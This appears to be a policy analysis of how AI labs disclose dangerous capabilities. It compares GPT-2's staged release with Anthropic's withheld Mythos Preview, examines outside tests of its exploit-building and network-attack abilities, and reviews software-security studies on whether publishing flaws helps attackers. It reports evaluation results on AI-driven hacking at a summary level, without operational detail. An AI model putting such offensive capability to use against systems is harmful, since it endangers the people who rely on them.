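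OpenAI published fairly good evidence of what GPT-2 could do, but much less evidence that it was dangerous. It listed possible misuses, including fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam, but reported no tests of any of them. Readers of the announcement couldn't tell whether people believed the model's text, or whether a spammer would find it cheaper than existing methods.

Many researchers objected. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hype and of spreading fear while preventing others from reproducing its work. Hugh Zhang, writing in the online magazine The Gradient, compared GPT-2 with Photoshop. He thought people could learn to distrust text, just as they had learned to distrust photographs because so many others could edit them. OpenAI had also briefed journalists before the announcement, which added to the suspicion that it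 wanted publicity.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and watched for misuse. A model with 355 million parameters came out in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, released their own model the same size as the full GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. It performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they tried.

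In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also published a survey by researchers at Cornell University, who had asked people how credible they found text from different versions of GPT-2. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI took the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremist groups could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for their causes.

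OpenAI had therefore described GPT-2's abilities accurately, but the misuse it feared had not visibly happened. This is weaker evidence that the fear was misplaced than it may seem, because until November people could only misuse the smaller versions and outsiders' copies. Some misuse could also have gone unnoticed, since spam from a model looks much like spam from a person, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

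The Cornell survey was the most useful evidence about danger, and OpenAI could have commissioned a similar survey before the February announcement. It only needed to show people some samples and publish the average ratings, which would not have helped anyone write fake news.

### What Anthropic published in April 2026

Anthropic published far more when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The system card is about 245 pages long, and a separate technical post describes the model's hacking in detail. Hacking was the main reason Anthropic withheld the model, but only seven pages of the card cover it. Much of the rest covers the model's alignment, its possible welfare and its performance at ordinary work.

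Anthropic states in a footnote to the card that its decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under the policy, the company assessed the risks from known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, and AI that speeds up AI research, but not hacking. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic withheld the model because of what its staff saw in testing, and in explaining the decision it did not give a score that would have led to a general release. Outsiders had no earlier commitment against which to judge the decision.

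Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview produced working exploits for the Firefox browser 181 times, while the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts. According to the system card, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in an older version of Firefox, and ran five trials on each group, 250 in all. If the 181 successes came from these trials, Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time.

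Two details make the result less alarming. Almost every success used the same two flaws, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had already patched. The test also left out the browser's process sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Overall, it could use four different flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use one, and only unreliably.

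Even expert readers could misunderstand the figure of 181 exploits. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, described them as 181 usable attacks built from flaws that Mythos had found. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, and the exploits would not have got past a normal Firefox sandbox by themselves. Anthropic had disclosed all of this, but it put the missing sandbox in a footnote to the post and mentioned the two repeated flaws only in the card.

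Carlini and colleagues also claimed that Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They could describe very few of the model's discoveries because over 99% were still unpatched. Those they described included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD (an operating system known for its security), a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, and a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD that gave an attacker complete control of a server. For some others, they published only hashes of the supporting documents.

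They also published some failures. After several thousand scans of Linux, the model could not build an attack that worked over a network, although it built several that worked for people who already had an account on the machine. It also found a serious flaw in software that runs virtual machines but could not turn it into a working exploit. Publishing these failures is modest evidence of good faith, because a lab that only wanted attention could have left them out. Readers could also see from them roughly where the model's limits were.

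### How far a sample of 198 reports can go

Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model had found thousands of other serious flaws. To support this, they asked contractors to rate the severity of the flaws in 198 reports. The contractors gave the same rating as the model in 89% of cases and a rating within one level of it in 98%. If the other findings were similar, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

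The sample of 198 reports is large enough that chance has a limited effect on the 89% figure, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. But the way reports were selected for the sample is a problem. The model ranked the files in each program by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws, and started with the most promising. Another copy of the model then read the reports and discarded those that were false or trivial. Anthropic sorted the remaining reports and sent the most severe to the contractors.

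Each step removed doubtful cases, and a model probably rates clear-cut flaws more accurately than doubtful ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 400 of 1,000 reports are clear-cut, and the model rates 90% of those correctly but only 60% of the other 600. Its accuracy across all 1,000 is 72%. If the sorting passes only clear-cut reports to the contractors, they will measure 90%, and checking more reports of the same kind won't correct the overestimate.

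The 198 reports are therefore evidence only about other reports sorted the same way. They can't show how often the model's first impressions were right, or how many of its unsorted findings were serious. They also measure agreement about severity, not the share of reports that describe a real flaw. Anthropic must have had a good idea of that share, since contractors were checking every report before it went to a maintainer, but the April post doesn't include it.

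In May, Anthropic published results from a much larger sample. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. The reviewers therefore gave exactly the same severity rating as the model for at most 62.4% of all the flaws, or 69% of the real ones. The 89% agreement in the April sample clearly didn't carry over to this larger one, though the April sample may have contained a different mix of flaws.

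The claim of "thousands" held up better. By May, the assessors had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws. The model had rated 6,202 open-source flaws as high or critical, and if the assessors confirmed the rest at the same rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would deserve that rating. This estimate extrapolates from a sample that Anthropic didn't describe as random, but the total would fall below 2,000 only if the rate were very low among the unchecked flaws.

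### What the critics asked for

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic hadn't published false-positive rates, which show how often a tool reports a flaw that isn't there. The essay on Schneier's blog made the same complaint about the model's unfiltered output and called the published cases a "highlight reel". It asked for independent audits and aggregate performance figures, but accepted that Anthropic appeared to be acting responsibly and that holding the model back was evidence of seriousness.

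A high rate of false alarms weakens the claim that a model is dangerous, as well as burdening the people who have to read its reports. If 95 of every 100 reported flaws are imaginary, an attacker needs enough skill to pick out the five real ones. A model that is usually right would be much more useful to someone with little training.

The April post partly answered Khlaaf's objection. Most of the flaws it discussed were errors in how a program uses memory, which software can detect automatically when the program runs. Carlini and colleagues had therefore not yet found a false positive in FFmpeg, and all 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had reported earlier were real. But they acknowledged they had no such check for flaws in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in. Khlaaf's objection was fair for those flaws and for the model's output as a whole.

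AISLE, a company whose AI system also finds and fixes software flaws, raised a different challenge. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, extracted the relevant code, and gave it to eight small or cheap models. All eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). Only one fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw. Fort concluded that the system around the model matters more than the model itself, a conclusion in which AISLE has a commercial interest because it sells such a system.

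The experiment left out the hardest part of the search. Mythos Preview had started with whole programs, while the small models saw one suspicious passage with an explanation of what it did. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the small models also received hints about which kinds of flaw to look for. Fort acknowledged much of this and wrote that the tests didn't show small models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish.

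A follow-up test two days after Anthropic's announcement checked for false alarms. A reader had pointed out that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after the code was fixed. Fort ran six models on the flawed and the fixed versions, three times each. All six found the flaw every time, but only one consistently recognised that the fixed version was safe, and three called it vulnerable in every run. A model that reports the flaw in both versions hasn't shown that it can detect it, so the original result of eight out of eight was much less impressive than it looked.

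AISLE later claimed to have closed part of the gap. Its *System Over Model* reports that a simple scanner running small models repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look, and that maintainers had confirmed new bugs it found in FreeBSD. This is better evidence that cheap models can search whole programs. But AISLE already knew about the showcased flaw when it built the scanner, so the new bugs are stronger evidence than the rediscovered flaw.

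### Outside tests of hacking and exploits

The best support for Anthropic's claims came from people who used the model. About a week after the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of an early version of Mythos Preview. The model succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level challenges, which require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model could complete tasks at this level before April 2025.

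The institute also ran the model in a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in, but said it couldn't tell whether well-defended ones were at risk. The model failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial system.

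OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5, and in May AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had also completed the company network attack in three of ten attempts. It was reasonable to suspect that Anthropic had been too cautious if a public model was just as good.

But AISI had also received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Anthropic's partners had been using this stronger version since April. People who compared GPT-5.5 with the early version were right that the two were close, but they were using the wrong version for the comparison. Stating the version alongside every result could have prevented much of the argument.

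Two new tests measured models' ability to build exploits more directly. In ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, a model receives one of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, along with its patch. The model then tries to build an exploit with V8's own sandbox switched on. Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process for 21 of the flaws. No other model did so for any flaw under the same conditions. The only other model on the scoreboard to succeed did so for two flaws, using a private set of tools.

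ExploitGym is broader, with 898 known flaws in the Linux kernel, V8 and many other programs. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Counting successes that used a different flaw in the same program, the totals were 226 and 36. According to Epoch AI, the test's designers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws could lead to a full exploit. At the middle of that range, Mythos Preview's 157 successes are about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

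ExploitGym ran with several standard protections switched off, so the figure of 157 overstates what the model could do to well-maintained computers. ExploitBench is closer to real conditions, and the gap between Mythos Preview and other models was wider there. The model started both tests with the location of the flaw, so neither measured its skill at finding flaws.

Anthropic also ran the Mythos Preview trials itself in both tests, since few others had the model. ExploitBench's designers verified the results from Anthropic's transcripts, and a computer scored every exploit without human judgement. A lab would struggle to fake a working exploit under those rules. It could more easily run more attempts than it reported, though all models had the same number of official trials. But extra attempts would be unlikely to explain a result of 21 successes against none.

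Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking tests into one scale to compare models over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, and Epoch AI relied on published scores, some of them from the labs. But the estimate agrees with the separate tests, and the gap had not shown up on several of the older tests because both models scored close to the maximum.

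In April, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at turning a known flaw into a working attack, and outsiders confirmed this within about two months. Anthropic may not have been able to show it in April with public tests. Cheng and colleagues say none of the tests available then was hard enough, and the two that confirmed the claim came out only later.

### Finding flaws

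It is much less clear how far Mythos Preview improved on earlier models at finding flaws. Some partners reported large gains. While testing the model, Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

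Epoch AI found a similar jump in public records. The number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, so these organisations were also searching much harder. An earlier model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

A fair comparison would give two models the same code and the same budget. In the closest test in the April post, which got little attention from critics, Carlini and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview once each on roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects. Opus 4.6 caused basic or slightly more serious crashes in around 250 to 275 cases, and Mythos Preview in 595. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. This suggests a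 real improvement in finding flaws, but Anthropic gave the models the same number of runs and didn't say what each model's runs cost. A cheaper model could have made more attempts for the same price.

Mythos's results were less impressive on curl, a tool for transferring data that runs in billions of devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan in May of curl's 178,000 lines of code. The scan reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team decided that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug, leaving one vulnerability of low severity. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing.

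New flaws were unusually hard to find in curl. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, and the Mythos report predicted that further flaws would be unlikely in the most heavily tested parts. Stenberg never used the model himself. Someone else ran the scan, and readers don't know how much time or money it took. The report describes checking suspected flaws by reading the code, whereas Anthropic's method also had the model run the program. This difference could explain some of the false alarms.

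Even with those allowances, Stenberg's result counts against the strongest version of Anthropic's claim. If Mythos Preview could find many serious flaws that earlier AI tools always missed, curl would be a good place to find them, because those tools had just searched it. Epoch AI gave the result similar weight, and thought the model's main advantages in this area were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. The curl scan didn't test how well the model builds exploits, so it has no bearing on that part of Anthropic's claim.

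### Counting flaws and fixes in November

By November, the argument had moved to how many of the reported flaws had been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used figures from Anthropic's public ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. As of 2 November, Anthropic had 37,966 findings in total and had listed 7,349 of them. It had marked 217 as fixed, only 15 more than in September.

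Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks the list down further. Without 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn reports, 5,276 flaws remain. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of these to maintainers who hadn't yet fixed them, and was preparing to report another 193. The other 217, about 4%, had been fixed.

That 4% is probably too low. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 629 known patches on the same date, and VulnCheck itself had found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also leaves out fixes by partners such as Microsoft and Cisco in their own products. Outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project.

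The number of fixes is a poor measure of the model's ability. A flaw may stay unfixed because it isn't real, because it isn't serious, or because a volunteer has many other reports to read. In May, Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The low number of fixes shows that finding flaws has helped less than Anthropic's partners hoped, but a model that finds flaws faster than people can repair them could still be very dangerous if attackers used it.

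VulnCheck also noted that attackers had used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities, and took this as a sign that the danger was overstated. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic told the maintainers about these flaws privately and kept the model away from criminals. If those precautions worked, there would be few attacks even if the flaws were serious.

The number of duplicates, which rose from two in September to well over a thousand in November, is more informative. VulnCheck attributes the rise to other people finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. If that is right, the flaws were real, but people could find them without Mythos Preview.

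False alarms became easier to see when Anthropic stopped checking every report. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. By May, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,129 unchecked reports at their request, and in October it launched a scanner whose findings maintainers check themselves. Curl published 34 reports from the scanner. Its maintainers had confirmed six as low-severity flaws, rejected 19 and were still assessing nine, so 24% of the 25 reports they had decided on were real.

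Curl's result and the 94.2% success rate on Anthropic's dashboard measure different things, though VulnCheck saw a contradiction between them. The dashboard's rate covers reports that people had reviewed, while curl's reports came straight from the scanner. Curl is also a very hard target, and the scanner may use newer models than Mythos Preview. Still, curl's result is much worse than the rate Anthropic advertises, and it is closer to the rate before anyone had cleaned up the output, which Khlaaf and the essay on Schneier's blog had called for in April.

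### What Anthropic could have published in April

One alarming claim has had almost no outside testing. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and woke up to a complete, working exploit. This matters more for misuse than most of the scores do because it concerns uplift for non-experts, and experts could already write exploits. The post doesn't say how many engineers tried, how many succeeded, or how much help they had from tools their colleagues had built. AISI, ExploitBench and ExploitGym all tested the model, but none compared novices with and without it.

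It is also still uncertain how Mythos Preview would do against a company whose security staff were watching. Anthropic reported in the card that the model failed to find a new way out of a properly configured and fully patched sandbox, which gave readers some reason to doubt that it could defeat every defence.

Publishing a few more numbers in April would have shortened the dispute. The table lists the main ones, with a judgement of how much each would have helped someone planning an attack.

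| Figure missing from the April post | What it would have helped to settle | What readers learned later | Help to a misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of checked reports that described real flaws | Whether the reports sent to maintainers were mostly false alarms | 90.6% in May | None |
| Share of the model's first findings that survived filtering | How much skilled checking a user would need to do | Still unclear; curl's unchecked reports give a hint | None |
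| Number of different flaws behind the 181 Firefox exploits | How broad the result was | Already in the system card: nearly all used the same two | None |
| What an earlier model found in the same code for the same money | Whether the model was better at finding flaws or Anthropic had searched harder | Still unclear in June, according to Epoch AI | Little |
| How many untrained engineers tried to get an exploit, and how many succeeded | Whether the model made novices dangerous | None of the later tests measured this | Little |
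| Which version outside testers used | Whether their results applied to the partners' model | Epoch AI explained the difference in June | None |

Publishing the comparison at equal cost carries some risk, because if the earlier model did well, attackers would learn that a model they already had was good enough. But Carlini and colleagues had already revealed this in the same post, where they advised defenders to start using public models immediately because Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked.

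## Whether published details help attackers: the record in software security

Labs that hold back technical details usually argue that publishing them would help attackers. The best data on this comes from software security. Thousands of flaws become public every year, some with full details and some without, and researchers can count the attacks that follow.

### Attacks before and after publication

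Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used honeypots, computers connected to the internet to attract attackers. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so attacks on it are easy to recognise. Fourteen honeypots recorded their traffic during nine periods, each about a week long, between November 2002 and December 2003. Arora and colleagues picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted the attempts to exploit each one. In each period, a flaw was secret, public without a patch, or public with a patch.

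They then compared the change in attacks on public flaws with the change over the same time in attacks on secret ones. By this measure, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and releasing a patch for an already public flaw removed 0.48. Both estimates are shaky. Nearly all of the 0.74 comes from three of the eight comparisons between periods, and none of the eight shows a difference clearly greater than chance. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks.

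The results also depend on the statistical method. When Arora and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between flaws, publication added only about 0.11 attacks a day, and patching a public flaw seemed to add 0.17. When they also accounted for the time since publication and patching, they again found that patching a public flaw reduced attacks.

Arora and colleagues' figures on the speed of attacks may be more useful. On average, the first attack came 40 days after a vulnerability was published without a patch, but 16 days after one was published with a patch. They concluded that attackers were learning from the patches.

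Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, studied 2.4 billion alerts from 2006 and 2007, generated by systems that monitored the networks of 960 firms for attacks. They compared attacks on software flaws that the finder had made public immediately (full disclosure) with attacks on flaws that the finder had first reported privately. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more firms, and a firm that had not yet been attacked was more likely to be attacked on any given day. But the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on the fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner.

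In their summary for LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that full disclosure also led defenders to act sooner, so attackers gave up and moved on to other flaws. So they don't conclude that limited disclosure is better. However, the same number of attacks can do more harm if they come earlier. The alerts recorded attempts, and an attempt in the first week is more likely to succeed than one made after most firms have installed a patch.

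Full disclosure also made a bigger difference in periods when researchers reported many flaws, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked security staff. A lab with thousands of flaws to disclose would create such a period itself if all its deadlines expired in the same week, so it would do better to spread the deadlines out.

### How much the type of detail matters

Publication also pressures software companies to fix flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, by Arora, Telang and two colleagues, used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. It found that, at any given moment, a company that hadn't yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. For example, if a company had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, there would be an even chance of a patch within about 69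 days. At 2.5% a day, that would fall to about 27 days.

A working exploit saves an attacker more effort than a description of the flaw does. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports research that found that exploit code came out before the patch about a third of the time, and that attackers then gained a 98-day advantage over defenders. Lemos's *Network Defenders Have About a Week to Patch Flaw, Study Finds* cites a 2012 academic paper that found that attacks using a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, rose by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure. That was the extreme case, and the number of attacks before disclosure can be tiny because attackers often use a secret zero-day against only a few chosen targets.

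Most public exploit code never leads to a known attack, however. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 of the flaws published in 2025. According to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*, attackers had used only 422 of the year's flaws by the end of 2025. Even if all 422 had public exploit code, they would make up about 4% of the flaws with such code. Much of what is posted as exploit code is useless. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, writes that when VulnCheck's reviewers reject a supposed exploit on the code-sharing site GitHub, the most common reason is that it contains no exploit code.

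### Why these studies can't settle the question

The flaws published in full are not a random sample. A researcher may be more likely to publish a flaw when it is in popular software or when the software's maker has ignored a private report, and attackers might have been more interested in those flaws anyway. A study can control for the type of software and the severity of the flaw, but not for everything that attracts an attacker.

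Another problem is that security systems recognise many attacks by comparing traffic with descriptions of known ones, which security firms often write after a flaw becomes public. Some of the apparent rise in attacks may therefore be due to better detection. Honeypots avoid some of the biases of company records, but they attract too many trivial attacks and too few sophisticated ones, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge. These data also omit flaws that attackers used but nobody ever published.

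Mitra and Ransbotham's results are fairly good evidence that full disclosure makes attacks happen sooner, because they cover so many firms. Both studies are much weaker evidence about how many attacks a publication causes, and neither measured the damage. The data are also nearly twenty years old or older, from when automatic updates were less common.

### The DNS flaw of 2008

The closest precedent for a lab's announcement of a withheld model is probably the disclosure of a flaw in DNS, the system that turns a website's name into a computer's numeric address. In early 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way for attackers to plant false addresses, so that someone who typed in their bank's name could end up on a criminal's copy of its website.

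On 8 July, Microsoft, Cisco and other companies released patches together, and Kaminsky announced the flaw without explaining it. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public until a conference talk on 6 August, which would give network operators about a month to install the patches.

Some experts, including Thomas Ptacek of the security firm Matasano, suspected that Kaminsky was publicising an old problem. Kaminsky then explained the flaw by telephone to Ptacek and another researcher, Dino Dai Zovi, and both said publicly that it was real and serious. Ptacek withdrew his criticism the day after the announcement.

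On 21 July, Thomas Dullien (known as Halvar Flake), a researcher whom Kaminsky had not briefed, published a largely correct guess about the flaw. Matasano had prepared an explanation to publish once the details were out, and posted it the same day. The firm soon took the post down and apologised, but others had already copied it. Exploit code was public by 23 July, two weeks before Kaminsky's talk.

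Kaminsky's secret therefore lasted 13 days instead of the planned 29. Dullien's guess is an example of an attention hazard, because experts learned from the announcement that there was something serious to find and roughly where to look. But Kaminsky couldn't have said nothing, because operators needed a reason to install the patches quickly.

The case also gives some support to private review. The sceptics changed their minds within a day, after a telephone call, while the public still had no technical details. But a firm whose researcher Kaminsky had briefed then confirmed Dullien's guess, so private review also had a drawback.

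Anyone could study how DNS worked, so a clever outsider needed only a hint to find the flaw. But to reproduce a withheld model's abilities after reading a press release, an outsider would still have to train a similar model, steal one or wait for someone else to release one.

### When a patch gives the flaw away

The companies that patched DNS chose a fix that made forged answers harder to use in general, so the patch revealed fairly little about Kaminsky's method. Most patches reveal more. An attacker can compare a program before and after the patch, see what changed, and attack people who haven't installed the patch. Security researchers use the term N-day for a flaw that is public but not yet patched everywhere.

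Turning a patch into an exploit used to take specialists a long time. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 patched flaws took a month or more to exploit, and reports how quickly Anthropic's models could turn patches into exploits.

They first gave six models 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 produced two, two other models produced one each, and the remaining two produced none. The fixes had typically been visible in Firefox's public source code for 19 days before users received them in a new version, so an attacker with a similar model could have had an exploit ready before most people could update.

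For Windows, whose source code isn't public, the test covered 21 flaws. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the computer, for a total of $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. None of the other models built one. Microsoft had described 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14.

These conditions were easier than those of a real attack. The Firefox test used the browser's code engine by itself, so an attacker would still need a way past the browser's other defences. The Windows exploits work only for someone who already has access to the computer. Anthropic had also switched off its public models' safeguards. An attacker would also have to find suitable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

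Anthropic tested its own models, but lenient grading could not easily have inflated these scores. A Firefox exploit counted only if it worked on the old version and failed on the patched one, and a Windows exploit had to work again on a fresh machine. The Windows flaws also dated from after the models' training data ended.

If attackers can work this quickly from a patch, there is much less reason to hold back a technical write-up once the patch is out. According to Tenable (2026), Verizon's annual report on data breaches put the median time to install a patch at 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Suppose an attacker needs 30 days to build an exploit from the patch alone and 5 days with a write-up (all attack times here are made up). An organisation that patches after 43 days is exposed for 13 days without the write-up and 38 days with it, so publishing it adds 25 days of exposure. If an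 attacker using a model needs 12 hours from the patch alone and 2 hours with the write-up, publishing it adds 10 hours.

This reasoning applies only after a patch is available. Before then, attackers have no patched code to compare with the original, and a detailed description could save them the whole search for the flaw. The reasoning also depends on attackers having a model as good as Mythos Preview at this work, an assumption that became more reasonable once strong open-weight models were available.

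### Far more flaws, but not as many more attacks

Attacks on known flaws are increasing, as expected if AI has made exploits so easy to produce, but much more slowly than the number of known flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published vulnerabilities by 13 November 2026. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

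VulnCheck estimates that attackers have exploited about 1.4% of published software flaws. The share was the same in the first half of 2026, and *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in that period. The share was higher in earlier periods. It was 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), and 2.7% in late 2023.

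VulnCheck calculates this percentage by dividing the number of flaws that attackers started using in a period, including old flaws, by the number published in that period. Because the number published is growing rapidly, a steady percentage still means more exploited flaws. If the percentage stayed at 1.4% until mid-November, attackers had started using about 1,400 flaws by then, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck added to its list in all of 2025.

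Other counts also show a rise. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Cisco's security researchers found 105% more published flaws than a year earlier, but only 37% more additions to the US government's list of exploited ones. Microsoft's October patches covered 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had used one. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google counted 141 flaws that became public and came under attack in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, a 67% higher monthly rate. Google's researchers attributed the increase to attackers exploiting high-risk flaws quickly, not to a large number of new zero-days, which fits the results of the N-day study.

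The evidence on whether attackers are exploiting published flaws faster is mixed. Garrity found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But attackers used only about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in earlier periods. In 23% of cases, they were already using the flaw on or before the day it became public, so publication can't have prompted those attacks.

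Garrity also found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 0.8% to 2.2%. This result doesn't suggest that AI finds unusually dangerous flaws, but it is too early to rule that out, because many of these flaws were recent and attacks often begin months or years after publication.

None of these counts separates flaws published with full details from those published with a brief notice, so they can't show that details are harmless. But they show that attackers ignore most published flaws, which means the risk from publication is concentrated in a small number of them. A lab can reduce the danger quite a lot by being careful about publishing serious flaws in widely used software, even if it publishes the rest.

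### What carries over to tests of a model

The details of a software flaw can help an attacker even without the model that found it. The software studies therefore apply fairly well to such details, including those of the unpatched flaws that Anthropic withheld in April. They also apply to transcripts of hacking tests, because these may describe flaws that the model found.

A test score is much less useful to an attacker. Someone who reads that Mythos Preview built eight exploits from 18 Firefox patches can't build any of them from that number. To benefit, they need a similar model or the ability to develop one. The score still creates an attention hazard, and the reported cost of $2,000 per exploit is probably more tempting than the success rate, because criminals can see that the attempt is affordable.

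Defenders can use the same results without a model. A company that learns how quickly AI can exploit a patch can shorten its update schedule that same week. Xiao and colleagues advised defenders to update faster, and noted that Mozilla had recently begun shipping small releases weekly instead of roughly monthly. In this case, publishing the results seems to have helped defenders more than attackers, although nobody has measured how either group responded.

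Elicitation methods fall between software flaws and test scores in how much they help attackers. Attackers can use a good set of prompts and tools, as they can an exploit, but only if they have a capable model.

| Published detail | What an attacker needs to use it | When it loses its value | What the software record can tell a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific flaw or exploit | Some skill, but not the lab's model | When users install a patch | A good deal, since the studies measured this |
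| An elicitation method | A model capable enough to benefit | When public models do as well without it | Something about reusable tools, but little about the size of the effect |
| A test score or description of an ability | A similar model, or the means to build one | When similar models are common | Little, apart from the attention that an announcement can attract |

The N-day study shows how much the value of a method can depend on the model. With the same Firefox setup, different models produced from zero to eight exploits. Publishing that setup would have been little help to someone with one of the weakest models. It might have saved weeks of work for someone with a model close to Mythos Preview, or no time if they could easily have built the setup themselves.

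The risk from a published method is hard to predict because it depends on what public models can do. It may be low while they are too weak to use the method, rise as they improve, and fall again once they can do the same things without it. The risk from a published software flaw usually follows a simpler course, falling as people install the patch.

Anthropic's study changed the model but kept the setup the same, so it doesn't show how much a better setup could improve a weak model. In ExploitBench, the only model besides Mythos Preview to succeed used a private set of tools, so the setup may matter. A lab deciding whether to publish its method would want to know how much those tools helped, which requires testing the same model with and without them.

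## What withholding details achieved in pathogen research

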